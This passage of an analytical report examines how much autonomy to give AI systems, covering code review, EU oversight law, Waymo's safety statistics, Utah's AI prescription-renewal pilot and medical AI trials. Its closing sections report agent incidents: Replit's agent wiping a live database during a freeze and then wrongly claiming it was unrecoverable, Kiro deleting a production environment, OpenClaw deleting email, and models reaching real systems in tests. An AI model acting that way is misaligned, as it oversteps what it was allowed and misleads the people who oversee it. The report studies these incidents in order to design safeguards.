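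The company coped mostly by having people review less. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People wrote review comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%. The total number of changes had also tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The obvious measures of quality did not get worse. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that quality collapses when people stop checking the code. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good, or the human reviewers had been catching little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Changes are easy to reverse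 in software, which is one reason a company can risk testing this in practice.

Other evidence suggests the company was not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and found that human review declined as signs of AI automation increased. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code, whether or not AI had written the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no evidence that AI review tools eliminate the difficulty of keeping up. Its interviews suggest that overloaded teams are more likely to adopt these tools, so the survey cannot show whether the tools reduce the load.

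Human approval limits an AI system's autonomy less than it seems to when the reviewer doesn't have time to check the work properly. A reviewer with eight hours to read 48 changes can spend ten minutes on each. With 480 changes, that falls to one minute, though the signed approval looks the same. To keep review effective, an organization has to limit how much the AI produces, hire more reviewers, or decide openly which work can go ahead unreviewed. For unreviewed work, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) emphasizes ways to undo an agent's actions, since nobody will catch an error before it takes effect.

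### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

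Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people from faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because officers who discuss a match first are likely to make the same error, much as two similar models do. The law allows exceptions to this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

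The article also mentions automation bias, requiring the system's provider to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since its doctors had been trained about this tendency. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. An overworked reviewer may know about automation bias but still have only one minute per case. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

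These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before these dates get a grace period. For example, a company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

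## Evidence of safety and the case of driverless cars

A regulator deciding whether a system may act without human checks would want a long record of it acting alone without serious mistakes. But the system cannot build that record until someone lets it act alone. It may therefore be safe enough for years before anyone can show that it is, and an unsafe system may look just as good for much of that time.

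### The rule of three

Suppose that software has renewed 1,000 prescriptions without a serious error. If its true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of getting n renewals in a row right is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

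p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 renewals without a serious error, that limit is 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000, the standard in the example of the $2 million injury, would take 300,000 renewals without a serious error.

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Software with a clean record over 1,000 renewals might fail once in 500 or once in a billion, and the record is too short to tell which. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim then takes over 50% more trials.

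### Road deaths and air disasters

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. There were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

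Cars that are safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is far too strict to verify with any such test. By the rule of three, verifying it would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or 10,000 airliners flying day and night for 34 years. Engineers instead estimate the system's failure rate from those of its parts. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to support the figure for each unit. But this works only if the units fail independently, which separately written programs and AI models often do not.

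Road safety researchers can count lesser harms, which happen more often. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates. A fleet would need only 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse. But a car could avoid most minor crashes and still occasionally cause a fatal one.

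Developers can also test safety in simulation. When Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused these crashes, the simulations could not reveal new kinds of crash that software might cause.

Waiting for proof can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on the cars being slightly safer from the start, which nobody can yet show. In 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 miles there without a driver. An average Phoenix driver would be expected to have 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so a record with no injury crashes would have been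 almost no evidence of safety. Waymo had to rely on simulation and on tests with a person behind the wheel.

### Updates and new places

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, identifies the faulty software as the versions from August 20, 2025 until just before the November 5 release. If that is correct, an update introduced the fault, and no amount of driving before that update could have ruled it out.

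A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets a major update every 11 weeks collects 44 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, that mileage supports only an upper limit of 6.8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate RAND used in its calculation. The company would therefore replace each version long before it had enough miles to prove that version safe.

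Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few for a comparison, and it tests each new release separately before the cars use it. Pooling is reasonable if most updates are harmless. But if one update in 50 introduced a serious fault, miles driven on the old version could not, on their own, justify more than 98% confidence in the new one, and the chance that ten updates in a row would introduce no such fault would be 82%.

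Evidence of safety in one place is weaker when the same software is used somewhere new, because a brittle system may fail in conditions that were rare in its earlier driving. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too little, and covers no cities that get much snow. Although the comparison is good evidence about ordinary streets in Phoenix, it is therefore weak evidence about driving on a freeway in snow.

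### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
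| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo's researchers weight each area by how much Waymo drives there, because crashes are more common in dense districts. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

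Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described these methods in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the first covering 7.1 million miles and a later one 56.7 million. In the later paper, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The figures are now 93% and 86%, so the advantage has lasted while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. It is largest at intersections, where Waymo has had 15 injury crashes and 404 were expected. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes (88, with 169 expected), partly because the Waymo is usually in front.

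The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%. For crashes involving injuries, the reduction was 81%.

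The two analyses differ most in their estimates of how often human drivers crash. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's estimate adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts where its taxis work, whereas the IIHS figure averages the whole urban area. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison between Waymo's own injury rate for all its cities (0.67) and the IIHS rate for human drivers (1.49), Waymo's rate is 55% lower.

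Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This probably exaggerates the reduction in injuries, but it cannot explain why Waymo also has so few crashes in which an airbag deploys, because its airbags work in empty cars too.

The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Someone who would otherwise ride with a sober professional gains less from switching to a Waymo, but the public data isn't good enough to calculate how much less. Newer cars do not seem to explain Waymo's better record. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models.

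This evidence does not extend to other companies, which do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly briefing.

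### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo's mileage has almost reached RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data* (2026), an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car hit the rider and drove off. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in a comparison with human drivers because the human death rate includes crashes in which a driver was not at fault.

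Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles of average driving would be expected to produce about 1.1. Average drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo's figures imply that three of its crashes caused serious injury or death, so between one and three were fatal. Over the same distance, average drivers would have one or fewer fatal crashes by chance about 2% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The estimate of six is also uncertain, because the IIHS rate includes faster roads than the ones Waymo mostly uses. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths.

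The evidence on serious harm overall is much stronger than the evidence on deaths alone. Waymo's cars had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has probably reduced deaths too, unless its rare serious crashes are unusually likely to be fatal.

### Restricted areas, safe stops and remote help

Waymo achieved this record partly by limiting the conditions in which its cars drive. A driverless car has an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves the plan for protecting passengers. In August 2026, the CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, more than six months after the company applied.

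Restricting the domain is also the fastest way to deal with a fault. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. The company changed its maps and weather limits the same day to keep cars away from such places, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It could do this before its engineers had changed the software so that cars would stop at floods.

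A driverless car can usually stop when it meets something it cannot handle. On a slow city street, stopping is mostly a nuisance to others, but it carries some risk. In 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was already stopped. Waymo's crash totals include any collision where another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, so the comparison with human drivers already accounts for that danger.

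Stopping also gives the car time to ask for help. A remote worker can look through the car's cameras and answer a question, such as whether a lane is open, while the software stays in control. One worker can serve many cars as long as they do not all need help at once.

In December 2025, a fire cut power to much of San Francisco and its traffic lights went dark. Waymo explained afterward that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that these requests had created a backlog. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars normally needs a minute of help every two hours, which keeps about eight workers busy at any moment. If each car starts asking every five minutes, the company needs 200 workers.

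Waymo's cars stalled at intersections until the company shut down the service. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that the cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. A stop that is safe for one car can be dangerous when hundreds of cars running the same software stop together. Waymo's crash statistics do not count the harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed this way.

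### Faults that came back

Waymo's cars continued to commit school-bus violations after the company tried to fix the problem. Waymo installed new software in November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December, which for these cars means a software update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing.

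Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, so the cars had fewer chances to fail than eight months would suggest. At least one earlier violation was caused by the human safeguard rather than the software. In January 2026, a remote worker wrongly cleared a car to pass a stopped bus.

Waymo's driving has gone worse on freeways, which its cars began using in California in November 2025. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that they drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. The company stopped driving on freeways in May, recalled 3,871 cars in June and resumed freeway driving in July.

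Eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on Waymo's recall filings. Waymo then tightened its limits on where the cars could go, but three more drove into a coned-off work zone on November 9. Two days later California called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them, and Waymo suspended freeway service nationwide, as reported in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The state let Waymo continue on surface streets.

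None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision, but a sample that small is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in almost one out of four work zone entries. The people most at risk are road workers on foot. In one incident, three Waymos entered the same work zone near Burlingame, which is the kind of shared error to expect from copies of one program.

A separate recall followed a crash in May. A Waymo car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software had not retained the officer's signal once the officer was out of view.

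Other cases are harder to judge. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under six, and Waymo argues that an attentive person would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are asking whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. The car's fast braking does not settle that question, which concerns its judgment before the child appeared.

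Cummings argued in 2021 that fixing such gaps one at a time was a stopgap, and the problems in construction zones support that view. But Waymo's record shows that a system can have many odd gaps and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Its strange failures attract more attention than the intersection crashes it avoids because human drivers would seldom make the same mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling, even though accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

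### Roles without a safe stop or a human baseline

Waymo's record on the streets where it has driven most is a counterexample to the conclusion that only limited autonomy is safe in high-stakes roles. Its software is brittle, yet it makes nearly all its driving decisions without approval. The company and its regulators mainly restrict where and when it may drive. Other organizations could likewise give software full control over a narrow set of cases, provided they can define the boundary and the software stays inside it. In the freeway incidents, the software misread the row of cones that marked the boundary.

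Many roles have no equivalent of pulling over. An autopilot cannot stop in midair, and a ventilator that switches itself off when its software encounters a situation it cannot handle may kill the patient. Suppose a system detects 95% of the situations it cannot handle. If it can stop safely each time it detects one, only the other 5% can cause harm. Without a safe stop, all of them can, so they would have to be 20 times rarer to keep the danger the same. Handing control to a person helps only if that person can understand the problem in time.

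Driving also has unusually good data on human performance, because police have recorded crashes and governments have estimated mileage for decades. Even so, two careful analyses of San Francisco differ about fivefold in their estimates of how often human drivers have injury crashes. Most hospitals don't know how often their doctors renew prescriptions they should have stopped, so they have no human error rate to compare with that of software.

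A hospital could set a fixed limit on the error rate instead, but it would then have to find the errors. These are easier to miss than car crashes with injuries, because a patient harmed by a wrong dose may seem to be getting sicker from the illness itself. If the hospital detects only half of all serious errors, n renewals without a known error support an upper limit of 6/n instead of 3/n, so it needs twice as many renewals to support the same limit.

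Waymo could learn from its mistakes because each one endangered only a few people. Where a single failure could be a disaster, such as a long blackout across a whole region, nobody can let failures accumulate until there are enough to estimate how often they happen. Even after ten years without a disaster, the chance of one in any given year could still be as high as one in four, at 95% confidence.

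## Medicine and computer operations

Waymo's cars make almost all their own driving decisions within a restricted area. Hospitals and software companies more often hand over authority gradually, checking less of a system's work as they come to trust it. How much authority they can safely hand over depends on what information the system has, what it is allowed to do, and whether anyone can undo its mistakes.

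### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is the first state-approved program in the country that lets AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

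The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a procedure for renewing prescriptions with software. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise, it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent lab tests. It then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one.

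The list of permitted drugs includes vitamin D, for which a mistaken renewal would seldom matter, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which it could lead to a fatal bleed. Utah has removed two drugs that were originally on the list, the irregular heartbeat drug flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

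The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed extra safeguards for blood thinners. Before each refill, the software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days.

The memorandum defends the drug list on the grounds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That exclusion looks incomplete. The memorandum also describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring a blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list.

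### Why renewal is easier to delegate than diagnosis

Diagnosing a new patient requires choosing among many possible illnesses. When a prescription is due for renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for months without serious trouble. The software only has to decide whether anything has changed enough to stop the renewal or call a doctor.

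When the software is unsure, it can call a doctor, much as a self-driving car can pull over. A patient who waits too long may run out of medicine, but calling is usually safer than guessing. A 30-day supply limits how long a mistake can continue before someone looks at the case again.

Doctronic's own research is consistent with diagnosis being harder. In 500 urgent-care cases, its AI and a clinician agreed on the most likely diagnosis 81% of the time but had compatible treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, especially for minor illnesses. The study doesn't show who was right when the diagnoses differed, although expert reviewers preferred the AI's answer in about a third of those cases.

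The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often more complex than they look. A refill request can give a doctor the chance to notice that a condition is getting worse or that the drug is causing harm. The objection is strongest for the few patients whose circumstances have changed, who have little effect on an average score. If 50 out of 1,000 requests should be refused, software that renews everything will be right 95% of the time and miss all 50. The altered medical questions, in which a few changed details pointed to a new diagnosis, are a better test of whether software notices such changes than a thousand routine renewals.

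Utah lets AI diagnose patients in two pilots, both limited to low-risk treatments. Expect Fitness's software diagnoses women with pelvic floor problems and drafts exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla's software can diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels, but it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. Two doctors must independently approve each of the early prescriptions. Nolla can apply for lighter review only after the doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the software has not missed any patient it should have excluded. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

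### What Doctronic's first results show

Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

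For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would be approved by neither doctor. If the software had acted alone, all 720 would have gone to the pharmacy. Those 22 patients would not necessarily have come to harm, because a doctor might only have wanted a recent lab result.

The 97% approval rate is also biased upward, because a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had checked the 655 renewals that the first accepted and questioned 3% of them, there would have been about 20 more doubtful cases. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is reassuring about ordinary disagreements, but two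 doctors and an AI can all be wrong about the same patient.

The AI and the doctors reviewing it are most likely to be wrong together when they all lack the same fact. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A Surescripts record lists the drugs a patient has collected, but it may not show that the patient's kidneys have started to fail or that a hospital stopped the drug last week. If the patient doesn't mention it, both the AI and the doctor may approve the renewal.

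A full medical record would help, and the memorandum discussed requiring one unless the patient accepted a free video appointment. It recommended encouraging these options instead, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These patients may gain the most from automatic renewals, but the software is also likely to have the least information about them.

State officials argue that existing practice is no better informed. Utah pharmacists can already give patients an emergency refill of up to 30 days without a prescriber's approval, and doctors often approve renewals from a long queue without studying each patient's recent history. The officials concede that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot covers. Comparing the software with busy doctors is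 the right way to decide whether it would make patients safer, but nobody has measured how often those doctors renew a drug they should have stopped.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, states that officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. Since a doctor had to authorize every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctor together, and only weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. The company's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

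### How fast the doctors step back

Under the original agreement, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterward, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare describes a looser second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases.) The state has since changed the test for leaving phase one. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the state must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 successful renewals of allergy pills are almost no evidence that renewals of blood thinners will go well.

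By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error show only that the rate of serious errors is probably below 1.2%. Another 1,000 without one would lower that limit to 0.24%, which is still 240 times the rate of one in 100,000 that seemed tolerable when an error causes a $2 million injury. The case for going further therefore has to rest on the choice of drugs, the rules for calling a doctor and how little harm most errors would do.

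Monthly sampling will find frequent faults but is slow to find rare ones. If the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error among them, a 10% sample will include such an error about once every ten months. Complaints from patients and pharmacists may reveal the problem sooner.

Doctronic's cofounder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now refers too cautiously. That change would probably also let through some unsuitable renewals. Utah's officials, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

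Who pays for a mistake affects how cautious a company wants to be. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a review costs $20 and the company expects to lose only $200 from an error, the rule for acting alone would let it drop the review even if that added one error in every ten renewals. The state's memorandum proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's published rules now bar companies in these pilots from broadly disclaiming liability and require them to carry insurance for harm caused by the AI.

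### An AI that checks the clinician

An AI system can also check a person's decisions, which leaves the authority with the person. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested such a system with OpenAI in 2025. The tool, AI Consult, used the model GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to read, and red for a possible danger the clinician had to look at before continuing. The clinician could always overrule it.

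The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had the tool, AI Consult. Independent doctors then checked the records of more than 5,000 visits for mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year (roughly one in 18) and treatment errors in about 29,000 (roughly one in 14).

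This was a large study of ordinary care, so it is more informative than most tests on written cases. Its main weakness is that it measured errors in the records more convincingly than it measured patients' health. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result.

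A checker can be useful even if it is much too unreliable to make decisions. Suppose that clinicians make errors in 300 of 1,000 visits. The tool detects 100 of these errors and misses 200, and the clinicians correct half of the ones it detects. That removes 50 errors, a 17% reduction, which is about what Penda found for diagnosis. When the tool misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, provided that a green light doesn't make the clinician careless. Automation bias is therefore a risk here too, but at first clinicians often ignored red warnings, until Penda coached them to respond.

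Penda's result supports giving more clinicians an AI adviser, but the study did not test letting the adviser treat patients alone.

### Trials with patients in 2026

More recent trials have given AI a larger part in the visit. In a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Google's conversational system AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their appointments at a primary care clinic. A doctor watched each conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the patients' own doctors, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

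AMIE's performance is more impressive because the doctors could examine their patients and AMIE could not. But although none of the 100 conversations had an emergency stop, one could still be needed in every 33 conversations. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better because of AMIE.

A randomized trial at two Chinese hospitals, published in *Nature Medicine*, tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a summary for the doctor. The specialist still handled diagnosis and treatment. Among about 2,000 patients, those who had used the chatbot had consultations almost 29% shorter than those who had not.

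The strongest evidence for reducing human review comes from Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, whose full results *The Lancet* published in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this standard reading or to a group in which software scored each mammogram for risk. In the software group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, which cut the number of readings by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

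MASAI used specialized image software, so its results are weak evidence of how well a language model would diagnose. But the trial is a good example of how to hand over authority. The researchers let the software decide only how many people should read each image, and they followed the women long enough to find out whether removing a reader had done harm. Nobody has yet published such a trial for automatic prescription renewals.

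### Replit's deleted database

Software companies have given AI agents direct control more readily than hospitals have, partly because a software company can undo most changes to a program. It can undo changes to live data only if it has prepared for that.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

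The agent showed bad judgment, since a competent programmer wouldn't respond to a puzzling result during a freeze by overwriting live data. Its mistaken report about recovery could have turned a temporary loss into a permanent one. But it could do this damage only because it had permission to change the live database, and the only safeguard was a text instruction. Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one, so the same mistake would destroy test data instead. It also announced easier recovery from backups and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything.

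Rabanser and colleagues use a safety score that makes the value of such limits easy to see:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

The score weights a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, always with high severity, scores 0.98. If its owner restricts its permissions so that every violation has low severity, the score rises to 0.995, although the agent breaks rules as often as before. To get the same score without the restrictions, developers would have to reduce violations to 0.5% of tasks.

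The email deletions that Summer Yue blamed on compaction had a similar cause. OpenClaw still had permission to delete email after it lost the instruction that was supposed to control how it used that permission.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to its sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

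Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, saying that misconfigured access controls had given the engineer wider permissions than intended. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also stressed that the outage was limited to one region and one service, which customers use to examine their cloud spending. Amazon flatly denied a further claim that AI had been involved in a second AWS outage.

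The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, since Kiro could have chosen a drastic remedy and the permissions could have been too broad to stop it. Amazon is right that better access controls would have contained the damage whoever made the decision, but the use of AI may still have made a difference. An engineer with the same permissions might have seen that deleting the environment would interrupt the service, and chosen a slower repair. Amazon has not released the logs, which outsiders would need to know what the engineer asked for and what Kiro proposed before it acted.

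Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. This protects against mistakes by engineers as well as AI agents, and it reduces the agent's autonomy where a mistake would do the most damage.

### When an agent misjudges where it is

Some engineers let agents act freely in a test environment and restrict them only in the real one. This is sensible as long as the two are actually separate. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation. They came across signs that their surroundings were real but discounted them and carried on with the task.

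The instructions were wrong, so this was partly a human failure. People who are told that something is a test may also ignore signs that it is real. But the finding means that an organization should not depend on an agent to notice when a test has become real. The test network has to block outside access, and someone has to check that it does.

### How much autonomy people give agents

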